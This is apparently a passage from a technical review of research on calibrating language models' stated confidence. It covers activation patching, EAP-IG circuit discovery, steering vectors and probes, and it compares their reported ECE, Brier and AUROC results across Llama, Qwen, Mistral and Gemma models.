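However, the divergence is a lenient test. Suppose a model gives one answer the top rating with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, and otherwise gives the bottom rating. Mean confidence is 90% for the first answer and 60% for the second, yet the divergence is only 0.06, below the 0.1 cutoff that Seo and colleagues use for similarity. They also chose the answers without regard to correctness, and two wrong answers should get similar ratings anyway.

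Seo and colleagues' other results are harder to dismiss. Across three datasets, the stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B had an AUROC between 50% and 56%, barely better than chance. Both models still reported high confidence when the researchers replaced the answer with blank padding tokens.

That last result conflicts with the patching experiments, where corrupting the answer made Gemma 3 27B give its lowest rating. Model size probably isn't the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5 7B behaved much like Gemma under patching. The method of removal may matter, since padding leaves an apparently empty answer, while an averaged vector doesn't correspond to any word. The rest of the evidence is easier to reconcile, because a model may need some answer before it can produce a rating and still rate two plausible answers alike.

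Seo and colleagues built a fine-tuning method, also called ADVICE, to correct this. It trains the model on a right and a wrong answer to the same question, pushing their rating distributions apart and the mean rating for the right answer above that for the wrong one. For Gemma 2 9B, ECE fell from 21.9% to 6.2% on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, and AUROC rose from 52.7% to 77.4%. On MMLU, which was not used in the training, ECE fell from 21.0% to 5.6% and AUROC rose from 50.1% to 65.9%. Accuracy changed by at most about a point.

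After training, the model attended more strongly from the confidence request to the answer, and blanking the answer lowered its confidence. These results suggest that an inference-time edit could target the heads that carry information from the answer to later positions. They do not prove that the model had been overconfident because it neglected the answer, since the training also taught it directly which answers deserve high ratings.

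### Confidence in the model's own answers

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. When models stated confidence as a percentage, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found an average difference of 18 points across six models, ranging from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 for Qwen3 30B. The average was 15.8 points when they asked whether the answer was correct and measured the probability of "true", and 26.8 points when the model chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model, showed the same bias, with differences of 7.6 to 22.2 points.

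The researchers call this ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would have the opposite effect, making models more confident in a user's answer. The researchers suggest that a model implicitly trusts its own generation process. But in the main experiment, the model had not generated the answers it rated. The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn into the assistant's part of the conversation, so the markers showing who is speaking were enough to raise confidence.

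Their remedy is to move the answer into the user's message before asking for confidence, which requires no access to the model's weights or activations. On MMLU, this lowered ECE by an average of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 for the three ways of asking. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because three of the four options are always wrong, so lowering every rating would also reduce ECE. On GSM8K, where the model had to produce a number as its answer, the average reduction was 0.08 when confidence was given as a percentage.

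Overconfidence also remained after the change. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average total was 198% to 315% when the answer was in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% when it was in the user's turn.

The speaker markers come before the answer, so they can affect activations at the answer tokens, well before the readout position. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared only the models' replies, which doesn't show where the bias enters. A researcher could look for it by subtracting activations under one framing from those under the other, and could use the difference as a steering vector. The prompt change also takes little compute, which makes it a baseline that any internal edit should beat.

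### Uncertainty in the parts that recall facts

A model can hold information about whether it knows something without reporting it. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the network responsible for that information in eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe to predict the share that were right. The probe reads the last layer at the final token before the answer, so it estimates whether the model will get the question right, not whether a given answer is right.

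They then used causal tracing, a form of patching. For a question such as who owns Google Street View, they set the input vectors for "Google Street View" to zero, restored one activation at a time, and recorded both the probability m of the correct first token and the probe's output p. If the same parts support both, each restoration should bring back the same fraction of each:

(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

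In most cases, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variance in m. In 403 of 414 combinations of model and question, it fitted better than it did with the locations randomly shuffled (p < 0.05).

Teplica and colleagues also switched off whole attention and MLP blocks, one at a time. Changes in the probe's output again predicted changes in accuracy, but less well, with a median R² of 0.33. They acknowledge that removing an early or late MLP block can damage a model's general language ability, which could lower accuracy and disturb the probe without any specific link between the two. We should also expect some overlap because the probe reads the same activation from which the model produces its answer.

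Kumaran and colleagues, who worked with different models, also could not shift stated confidence at that position, just before the answer. The parts that recall a fact thus hold usable information about whether the model knows it, but they are a poor place to edit, because changing them would risk changing the answer and might not change the stated confidence. A probe can read the information there, and an edit can then act at the line break or the readout position, once the answer is fixed.

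## Can the components that inflate stated confidence be found and turned down?

Zhao and colleagues looked for components that raise stated confidence at the readout position, where every pathway that affects stated confidence ends. They tested two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on three sets of factual questions: PopQA, MMLU and NQOpen (3,610 questions drawn from Google searches). Turning down the ten highest-ranked components made stated confidence much better calibrated on PopQA and NQOpen and somewhat better calibrated on MMLU. The evidence that these particular components cause overconfidence is weaker than the evidence that turning them down improves calibration.

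### Turning a stated number into a signal

As in the example of Henry Feilden, the model answers a question and then rates its answer from 0 to 99 in a second prompt. To trace that number back through the network, the researchers needed a quantity with a gradient, and a written number doesn't have one. They used logits at the readout position instead. They chose six high numbers (70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99) and six low ones (0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30), took the logit of each number's first token, and computed the target-set logit difference:

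TSLD = mean logit of the high numbers − mean logit of the low numbers

When the researchers tested their circuits on PopQA, Qwen started from a TSLD of 10.05. Because logits are logarithmic, this makes a typical high number about 23,000 times as probable as a typical low one. Llama started from 4.79, a factor of about 120. TSLD uses a subtraction because an edit that merely damaged the model could lower all the logits together, whereas the difference falls only if the high numbers become less probable relative to the low ones.

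TSLD is still a rough stand-in for stated confidence. It gives 70 as much weight as 90, even if the model hardly ever states 70. Qwen2.5 also splits numbers into single digits, so "90" and "9" start with the same token. To check the measure, Zhao and colleagues changed the answer in the prompt and compared the change in TSLD with the change in stated confidence. On PopQA the correlation was 0.815 for Qwen and 0.734 for Llama, so TSLD accounted for 66% and 54% of the variance.

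The search itself relies on the same kind of change. For each question the model had answered wrongly, the researchers ran the confidence prompt once with the model's own answer and once with the correct answer in its place, keeping every other token the same. In the Feilden example, "architect" becomes "politician". They used a correct answer instead of a meaningless string because the model might react to the strangeness of the string, which has nothing to do with confidence. The effect of the swap is

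ΔTSLD = TSLD with the correct answer − TSLD with the model's wrong answer

If a model's confidence followed correctness, it would be more confident in the correct answer than in its own wrong one. In practice, the model was much more confident in the correct answer on some questions, much less confident on others, and about equally confident in both answers on the rest. The researchers kept only the questions where the model was confident in its own wrong answer and much less confident in the correct one, because opposite effects would have cancelled out in an average across the groups.

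The search uses only questions on which changing the answer made a large difference to stated confidence. This selection also explains an apparent conflict with Seo and colleagues, who found that stated confidence barely depends on the answer for typical questions.

### Estimating half a million effects

Activation patching could measure each component's effect on TSLD, but Zhao and colleagues wanted to score connections as well as components. They treated the model as a graph, with an edge from one component to a later one if the first's output feeds into the second's input through the residual stream. Qwen's graph has 527,743 possible edges and Llama's has 693,267. Patching them one by one would take about one run of the model per edge for every question.

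Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate from the gradient:

effect of edge a→b ≈ (change in a's output) · (gradient of TSLD at b's input)

The dot product multiplies the two vectors element by element and adds up the products. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, the procedure needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are.

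The estimate assumes that TSLD changes linearly between the two runs, which can be badly wrong. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which introduced the edge version, found that its scores explained only 27% of the variance in the effects measured by real patching and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects.

A gradient of zero can make the estimated effect wrong. Suppose a signal stays flat until an activation reaches 1, then rises by one unit for each further unit of activation. Moving the activation from 0 to 3 raises the signal by 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) addresses this by averaging the gradient at several points between the two runs, a technique called integrated gradients. At 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the gradients are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Multiplying their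 average, 0.6, by the change in activation, 3, gives an estimate of 1.8, close to the true value of 2.

The combined method is called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Zhao and colleagues used five points:

score(a→b) = [out_a(wrong answer) − out_a(correct answer)] · (g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄) / 5

Here g₀ to g₄ are the gradients of TSLD at b's input. Each component's score is the sum of the scores of all the edges attached to it, averaged over the selected questions.

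### What the search found

In Qwen, the highest-ranked components are nearly all late MLP blocks. Its layers are numbered 0 to 35, and the PopQA list contains eight of the twelve MLP blocks in layers 24 to 35, the MLP block in layer 0, and one attention head in layer 24. Llama's lists are more mixed. Head 3 in layer 14 ranks first on PopQA and NQOpen and second on MMLU, out of the model's 672 heads. A head in layer 13 also appears in all three lists, along with several early MLP blocks.

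The lists change little from one dataset to another. Qwen's PopQA list shares nine components with its NQOpen list and eight with its MMLU list. Any two of Llama's lists share eight components, and seven appear in all three. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence of a fixed mechanism in each model, which they call the Confidence Mover Circuit.

They tested the circuit in two ways. To see whether it was sufficient, they kept only the k highest-scoring edges and calculated how much of the effect of the answer swap remained:

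faithfulness = (T_circuit − T_correct) / (T_wrong − T_correct) × 100%

T is the TSLD, measured either with only the circuit's edges in place or in full runs with the correct or the wrong answer. Every curve passed 70% by about 2,000 to 3,000 edges and levelled off above 85%. Three thousand edges are less than 0.6% of Qwen's total and less than 0.5% of Llama's. EAP-IG doesn't guarantee such a result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that EAP-IG circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of four models, while circuits of the same size found by ACDC, a slower search method, kept 79% to 99%.

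To see whether the circuit was necessary, they removed its top 3,000 edges and kept everything else:

completeness = (T_full − T_without) / T_full × 100%

TSLD fell by 78.8% on PopQA and 74.9% on NQOpen for Qwen, and by 74.3% and 74.1% for Llama. Since logits are logarithmic, stated confidence wouldn't necessarily fall by three quarters too. Qwen's TSLD on PopQA dropped from 10.05 to 2.13, which still makes a typical high number about eight times as probable as a typical low one.

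### Testing components one at a time

Because edge scores are estimates, Zhao and colleagues also tested the top ten components directly. At the readout position, they replaced each component's output from the wrong-answer run with its output from the correct-answer run. In Qwen, the MLP block in layer 30 had the largest effect, followed by those in layers 35 and 26. In Llama, head 3 in layer 14 had the largest effect, ahead of the MLP block in layer 27 and the layer 13 head.

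Several of Llama's early MLP blocks had no effect. The researchers describe them as relays that pass the signal on without driving it. But the test changes only the readout position, which holds the same token in both prompts and, in the first few layers, has had little chance to collect information about the answer. An early block could therefore matter at the answer's tokens and still have no effect in this test. Either way, three of the ten components in Llama's PopQA list have no effect on their own at the position where the later edit takes place.

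The components' effects also overlap. For Qwen on PopQA, the reductions in TSLD from replacing each of the ten outputs separately add up to about 20.3, but replacing all ten together lowered it by only 8.5. A change in layer 26 alters what layer 30 computes, so the sum counts some of the same effect more than once.

### Two ways to turn the components down

Both edits act only at the readout position of the second prompt and use averages computed in advance from a small number of the selected questions. Running the edited model does not require correct answers.

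For mean ablation, h′ = μ, the average μ comes from N prompts containing the correct answer. Steering subtracts a multiple of the average difference between the two versions of the prompt:

h′ = h − αv, where v = (1/N) Σ [h(wrong answer) − h(correct answer)]

Each of the ten components has its own μ and v, and all share the strength α, which runs from 0 to 1. The two edits are closely related. If m is the average output with the wrong answers, then v = m − μ, and steering at full strength gives

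h′ = h − (m − μ) = μ + (h − m)

Mean ablation keeps only m, the component's average output. Steering also keeps h − m, the part specific to each question, so it could preserve differences in confidence between questions.

The table gives ECE first and the Brier score second. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Zhao and colleagues report only ECE.

| Model and dataset | No edit | Mean ablation | Steering with best ECE | Steering at α = 0.8 |
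|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.492 / 0.430 | 0.295 / 0.244 | 0.111 / 0.130 (α = 0.5) | 0.170 / 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.551 / 0.485 | 0.374 / 0.304 | 0.103 / 0.159 (α = 0.6) | 0.201 / 0.204 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 0.281 / 0.310 | 0.261 / 0.298 | 0.188 / 0.263 (α = 0.6) | 0.217 / 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.570 / 0.495 | 0.018 / 0.161 | 0.020 / 0.161 (α = 0.6) | 0.031 / 0.163 |
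| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 / 0.453 | 0.245 / 0.273 | 0.088 / 0.199 (α = 0.6) | 0.089 / 0.210 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.171 / 0.265 | 0.166 / 0.269 | 0.074 / 0.242 (α = 0.8) | 0.074 / 0.242 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 0.647 | 0.155 | 0.068 (α = 0.6) | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NQOpen | 0.626 | 0.615 | 0.109 (α = 0.6) | not reported |

Steering lowered ECE substantially in all eight cases. Mean ablation was much less reliable. It gave the lowest ECE in the table for Llama on PopQA but made almost no difference for Llama on MMLU or for the larger Qwen model on NQOpen.

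The gains on MMLU are smaller, partly because there was less overconfidence to remove. A model that states 50% confidence on every question gets a Brier score of 0.25, whatever its accuracy. After steering, Qwen's best score on MMLU is 0.263, still worse than that baseline, and Llama's is 0.242, only slightly better.

### Why more steering is not always better

For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, ECE improves as steering strength increases to 0.5 or 0.6, then gets worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong steering may disturb other computations the model needs for a sensible confidence estimate, or that the average vector may fit individual questions poorly, so a larger multiple of it adds more error.

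Judging by the scores in the table, the edit probably overshoots and makes the model underconfident. A model that stated zero confidence on every question would incur a penalty of 1 for each right answer and none for each wrong one, so its ECE and Brier score would both equal its accuracy. At a strength of 0.8, Qwen's two scores are both 0.170 on PopQA, and they are 0.201 and 0.204 on NQOpen. Qwen was therefore probably stating almost no confidence in any of its answers, while getting about 17% of the PopQA questions and 20% of the NQOpen questions right.

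A strength below 1 can overshoot because the effects of the components add up. Mean ablation replaces all ten outputs with their averages, so a late block can't respond to changes in earlier ones. Under steering, the late block does respond, and the edit then subtracts its vector as well. To a first approximation, steering therefore has the summed effect of ablating the ten components separately, multiplied by α. For Qwen on PopQA, that is a TSLD reduction of 20.3α, so a strength of about 0.4 should match the reduction of 8.5 from ablating all ten together. The measured results suggest an even lower strength, since steering at 0.3 reduced ECE more than mean ablation did. α is best treated as a setting to tune, because it doesn't measure the share of the confidence signal that the edit removes.

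The runs on Qwen2.5-7B stop at a strength of 0.6, where ECE was still falling on both datasets, so they can't show whether the larger model also overshoots at higher strengths.

### A near-perfect ECE from nearly constant confidence

Llama's ECE of about 0.02 on PopQA is the most striking result in the table, but its edited confidence seems to carry little information. Its Brier score under mean ablation is 0.161, almost the same as that of model B in the earlier example, which was right 20% of the time and always stated 20% confidence.

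The comparison depends on Llama's accuracy on PopQA, which we can estimate from its scores before the edit. If Llama was almost equally confident on every question, its Brier score was approximately the squared calibration gap plus a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy. Subtracting 0.570² from the Brier score of 0.495 leaves 0.170, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 22%. This is only an estimate, because Llama's confidence must have varied somewhat. At that accuracy, stating 22% confidence on every question would score 0.17, so mean ablation would be only slightly better than a constant.

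At high steering strengths, Llama also seems to settle on one low number for nearly every question, since its scores barely change as the strength increases. From 0.6 to 0.8, its Brier score on PopQA stays between 0.161 and 0.163 and its ECE between 0.020 and 0.031. On NQOpen, its ECE stays almost level at about 0.09. A fixed reply of around 20 would explain both results if Llama is right somewhat more often on NQOpen. In that case, Llama is so well calibrated on PopQA partly because the number it settles on happens to be close to its accuracy there.

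Llama's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better at a strength of 0.5 than at 0.6. The Brier score is lower at 0.5 (0.146), although the ECE is higher (0.063). If accuracy is between 20% and 22%, the resolution term of the Brier score must be at least about 0.02 at 0.5. A strength of 0.5 would therefore be better for a user who wants to know which answers to check.

Qwen's best setting on PopQA looks more useful than Llama's. At 17% accuracy, giving every answer the same confidence would yield a Brier score of 0.141 at best. Steering at 0.5 lowered Qwen's score to 0.130, even though its confidence was still miscalibrated by 11 points on average, so that confidence must have kept some information about which answers were right.

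### Does the circuit respond to errors?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit responds to the model's own answer, largely regardless of whether it is correct. The search had compared wrong answers with correct ones, so they also tried replacing the model's wrong answer with a different wrong answer. Confidence fell almost as much as it did when they substituted the correct answer.

The steering vector is therefore better described as the difference between an answer the model chose and one it didn't. This fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. But the model also chose its right answers, so the same components probably raise confidence in those too. Turning them down would then reduce justified as well as unjustified confidence. The published scores pool right and wrong answers,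 so they don't show how far confidence fell in each group.

When most answers are wrong, as on PopQA, lowering confidence on every answer still improves calibration greatly. The same edit would worsen calibration on a dataset where the model is usually right and only slightly overconfident. This may be another reason for the weaker results on MMLU, where the models are less overconfident to begin with.

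Another control may help locate where information about correctness enters the model. Zhao and colleagues repeated the search on the questions they had set aside because the correct answer raised confidence. The components they found were mostly attention heads, including head 3 in layer 26 and head 4 in layer 28 of Qwen, and none were in the original top ten. They present this as evidence that the original circuit is specific to cases where confidence collapses. The second list may also be more interesting for anyone who wants confidence to follow correctness, because its components respond in the right direction when the correct answer appears. However, the control used the correct answer, and another wrong answer might also raise confidence on the same questions. The calibration experiments turned down only the components on the first list.

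### Would other components have worked as well?

Zhao and colleagues don't report a test with ten randomly chosen components or with random directions of the same length. Without one, we can't tell how much of the improvement depends on the search. Stated confidence before the edit was far too high, so on PopQA and NQOpen almost any change that lowered it by the right amount would have improved ECE.

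The results for Qwen2.5-7B make this a serious concern. The model has 28 layers, and its top ten components on NQOpen are the MLP blocks of the last ten layers. On PopQA, they are nine of those blocks and one attention head. Taking the ten MLP blocks closest to the output, without any search, would have given nearly the same components. The Llama results are better evidence of a localised mechanism. When the researchers tested components one at a time, the same head, out of 672, had the largest effect on both PopQA and NQOpen.

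The agreement between datasets is also less informative than it looks, because circuits for different tasks overlap too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions, in several models including Llama-3.2-3B. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56. Two top-ten lists that share eight components have an index of 8/12, or 0.67. The datasets of Zhao and colleagues all used the same confidence request, so their lists should overlap more than the lists for addition and science questions, and they do, but not by much. The comparison is approximate because the two papers selected circuits of different sizes.

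When Li and Subramani switched off one task's circuit, accuracy on that task fell by about as much as when they switched off another task's circuit, with an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points. For most tasks, the circuits mattered more than random sets with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, so EAP-IG had found important components. But these components were important for the other tasks too, and most of them were MLP blocks that the tasks shared.

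Some evidence suggests that the confidence circuit differs from a general-purpose one. Zhao and colleagues reran EAP-IG on the same questions with the logit of the answer as the target instead of TSLD. The top ten components for recalling facts and the top ten for stating confidence had three in common (a Jaccard index of 0.18), and the edge scores of the two circuits were nearly orthogonal (a cosine similarity of 0.004). The ranking therefore depends on the behaviour being traced. A stronger test would be to turn down the fact-recall components at the readout position and see whether stated confidence improves less.

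The components found also depend on the search method. Li and Subramani repeated their searches with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different way of passing importance back through the layers. For the same task, the circuits from the two methods had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, less than the overlap between two different tasks under EAP-IG. Another method might therefore have given Zhao and colleagues a different top ten, possibly one that worked equally well.

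Even with a single method, the result depends on the sample of questions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled the original examples into 100 new datasets and ran the search on each. In GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, small changes in the data or settings produced very different sets of edges. Exact patching scores also varied widely from one input to the next, so the gradient approximation isn't the only source of the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a variant of EAP-IG whose circuits agree across resampled datasets at least as well as the original's, and usually better.

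The lists of ten components are probably more reproducible than the exact set of 3,000 edges, but less specific. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the components that appeared in at least half of the individual questions' circuits typically made up 88.6% of each circuit. The figure was 3.9% for single MLP neurons, although neuron circuits were much more specific to their task.

### Were the test questions independent of the search?

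Zhao and colleagues chose the steering strength using the evaluation data, which also included the questions they had used to identify the components and compute the averages. None of the scores in the table therefore comes from a fully separate test set.

The overlap probably inflates the scores only slightly. Each edit consists of ten average vectors and a single strength, which is too little to store the answers to thousands of questions. The choice of strength isn't critical either, since fixing it at 0.6 in all eight cases would have given an ECE between 0.020 and 0.188, never more than 0.034 above the best value in the table.

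Transfer between datasets remains untested. The similar lists of components suggest that an edit built on PopQA could also work on NQOpen, but the vectors might differ even where the components are the same. A researcher could test this by applying an edit built on one dataset to another, keeping the components, vectors and strength unchanged. MMLU would be the hardest test for an edit built on PopQA, because the models are right much more often on MMLU.

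## Can steering set the right confidence for each question?

Zhao and colleagues apply the same edit to every question, so it can't pick out the questions the model is most likely to get wrong. Two other methods give each question its own steering strength. Both need a direction that changes how confident the model sounds and an estimate of how confident it should be.

### Matching the wording to the spread of answers

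*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measures the uncertainty expressed in a reply's wording instead of in numbers. Asked for England's 29th largest city, a model might reply "Bournemouth" or "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". A second model, Llama 3.1 70B, rates how decisive each reply sounds from 0 to 1, and the reply's verbal uncertainty is one minus that rating. "I don't know" has the maximum verbal uncertainty of 1.

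To estimate how uncertain the model should sound, the researchers use semantic entropy. They sample ten answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B when McDonald's sold 1 million burgers, the answers fell into groups of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, so H was 1.42. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones give the maximum of ln 10, or 2.30.

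Ideally, a model would sound more uncertain when its answers vary more. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the two were only weakly related, with average correlations between 0.28 and 0.34 over three sets of factual questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, the correlation was 0.05. Some of this mismatch is harmless, because a model that replies "I don't know" ten times sounds very uncertain even though its answers don't vary and so have zero entropy. Llama consistently refused to answer 31% of the PopQA questions.

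To change the wording, Ji and colleagues built a contrastive steering vector, which is the mean activation over one set of examples minus the mean over another. The first set contained questions whose answers had a verbal uncertainty of at least 0.9, and the second contained questions whose answers had 0.05 or less. The researchers took the activations at the last token of each question and scaled the difference in means to length 1 in each layer. Adding the vector made the models sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more so.

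The strength of the edit is the gap between the two kinds of uncertainty:

α = H / ln 10 − u, limited to the range from 0 to a maximum

Here u is the question's verbal uncertainty. With an entropy of 1.42 and a verbal uncertainty of 0.12, α would be 0.62 − 0.12 = 0.50. Because α is never negative, the edit can only make the model sound less certain. It runs only on answers that a detector flags as likely hallucinations, meaning false answers presented as fact. The researchers set a maximum α for each model, from 0.4 for Mistral to 4.0 for Llama 3.1 70B. Since the published formula can't produce an α above 1, their code may rescale the gap for some models.

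The edit acts while the model writes its answer, so it can change the answer as well as its confidence. In one example, the question was which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East River. Without the edit, the model correctly named the Harlem River. With edit strengths of 0.14 and 0.70, it still named the river but began by expressing doubt. At 1.4, it declined to answer.

### Fewer confident errors, more refusals

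The table shows averages over TriviaQA, NQOpen and PopQA, before and after the edit. The first three numeric columns are percentages of all questions.

| Model | Confident wrong answers | Correct answers | Refusals | Correlation of the two uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 0.34 → 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 0.28 → 0.60 |
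| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 0.32 → 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 0.60 → 0.76 |

The edit reduced the rate of confident wrong answers by an average of about 30% in relative terms. It also lowered the rate of correct answers by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points. Average verbal uncertainty in the remaining correct answers rose only a little, from 0.17 to 0.20 in the smaller Llama model and from 0.06 to 0.10 in Mistral.

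Much of the improvement came from refusals. In Mistral, confident wrong answers fell by 17.8 points, of which 11.5 came from the model no longer giving a wrong answer and 6.3 from it hedging wrong answers it still gave. The split was similar in the smaller Llama model, but in Qwen hedging accounted for more than half of the reduction. Users may well prefer a refusal to a confident error, but the reduction partly measures how often the model abstains.

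Semantic entropy is also an imperfect guide to correctness. When asked to divide a third by a half, Llama consistently calculated 3 divided by 0.5 and answered 6. The entropy was zero, so the method would have no basis for adding doubt. The sampled answers to a question about the winner of the 2013 Grand National correctly named Auroras Encore but differed in details such as the jockey and winning time. These differences raised the entropy to 1.83, and the model declined to answer after the edit.

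Ji and colleagues also ran a control that Zhao and colleagues don't report, replacing the vector with random ones of the same strength. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the random vectors cut confident wrong answers from 23.3% to 20.1%, nearly as low as the 19.0% reached with the real vector. On NQOpen, the random vectors cut them from 40.2% to 35.2%, while the real one cut them to 26.2%. Results on PopQA were similar. The vector's direction matters, but part of the benefit comes from disturbing the model on questions it was already likely to get wrong.

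A vector built from TriviaQA alone worked almost as well on the other two datasets as the main vector, which combined all three. Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried predicting both uncertainties with probes. With the probes, the rate of confident wrong answers on TriviaQA was 22.3%, barely lower than with no edit. On PopQA it was 29.7%, compared with 21.6% when they measured the uncertainties by sampling.

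### An accuracy probe and a separate confidence vector

Miao and Ungar estimate accuracy from the model's activations, without sampling answers at inference time. They studied base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B with three prompts. A solve-only prompt asks for a solution and doesn't mention confidence. A confidence-only prompt asks how confident the model is, from 0 to 100, that it can solve the problem, and tells the model not to solve it. A joint prompt asks for both a solution and a confidence rating.

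To train the accuracy probe, they had the model attempt each problem 50 times with the solve-only prompt and recorded a, the share of attempts that were right. They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to the activation h at the last token of the prompt:

minimise Σ (a − wᵀh − b)² + λ‖w‖²

In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy on test questions. A similar probe for stated confidence explained up to 85%.

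The accuracy probe reads the activation before the model writes anything, so it can only estimate how likely the model is to solve a problem. This may be easier for mathematics than for factual recall, because the difficulty of a mathematics problem is often visible in the question. Kumaran trained a correctness probe on Gemma 4 31B with short factual questions. The probe's AUROC was 0.53 at the end of the question, close to chance, and 0.66 just after the answer.

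The confidence vector comes from a separate experiment. Miao and Ungar used 11 versions of the confidence-only prompt. One told the model that it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities, while another encouraged it to trust its reasoning. For each question, they took the mean activation over runs with a stated confidence above 75 and subtracted the mean over runs below 25. The steering vector v is the average of these differences over all questions:

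v = average over questions of [mean h (above 75) − mean h (below 25)]

A contrastive vector captures everything that differs between its two sets. Ji and colleagues compared different questions, so their vector may partly encode what makes a question obscure. Miao and Ungar avoided this by comparing runs on the same question, but the runs had different instructions, so their vector may partly encode having been told to be cautious. That vector could still be useful for calibration if adding it changes stated confidence predictably.

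Similar vectors work in models that write out long reasoning. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested them on AIME 2026, a set of competition math problems. A vector built from ratings on a 0–9 scale could move stated confidence close to either end of that scale when added from the middle layers onward.

### Two directions nearly at right angles

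To compare the accuracy probe with the one for stated confidence, Miao and Ungar calculated the cosine similarity of their weight vectors:

cos(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀw₂ / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The cosine similarity between the two probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. That model's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, so two random directions in it would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.017, positive or negative. The two probes are therefore only slightly more aligned than unrelated directions would be.

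Two weight vectors can be at right angles even if the properties they predict share information, because several directions may predict the same property. Miao and Ungar therefore found ten directions for accuracy and ten for confidence. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, about the same as for random sets. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. Removing the ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%, so there was some overlap in certain layers. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran also found that the directions for correctness and for standing by an answer were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of −0.01.

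Miao and Ungar conclude that the model knows how likely it is to be right but doesn't use this knowledge when it states its confidence. A probe alone supports only the weaker claim that the activations contain this information. Either way, moving the activation along the confidence direction adds no information about accuracy, so the right distance to move it for each question has to be determined some other way.

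### Rating and solving in the same reply

The relation between confidence and accuracy changed when Qwen had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply. Miao and Ungar compared the two using contrastive directions instead of probe weights. They subtracted low-confidence activations from high-confidence ones, and low-accuracy activations from high-accuracy ones. The cosine between the resulting directions reached +0.26 at layer 21 with the confidence-only prompt and −0.63 at layer 15 with the joint prompt, so under the joint prompt, activations that went with high confidence tended to go with low accuracy.

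These figures aren't comparable with the 0.04 from the probes. A regression corrects for features that merely vary along with the property it predicts, whereas a difference of means includes them. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, an unpenalised regression on a yes-or-no property has weights

w ∝ Σ⁻¹ (mean h when yes − mean h when no)

and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ can turn two overlapping directions into nearly perpendicular ones. The +0.26 and −0.63 also come from different layers, so the change within any one layer is probably smaller than the gap between them.

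Miao and Ungar call the reversal the reasoning contamination effect. They suggest that the effort of working on a hard problem registers as engagement and inflates confidence. But the joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Written reasoning therefore can't have caused the reversal, though the instruction to solve the problem may have.

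Other studies also give reason to doubt that reasoning generally makes stated confidence less accurate. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, tested six models trained to reason at length on six datasets and found that they expressed their confidence more accurately. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that models tend to state higher confidence after shorter or less elaborate reasoning, the opposite of what the effort explanation predicts.

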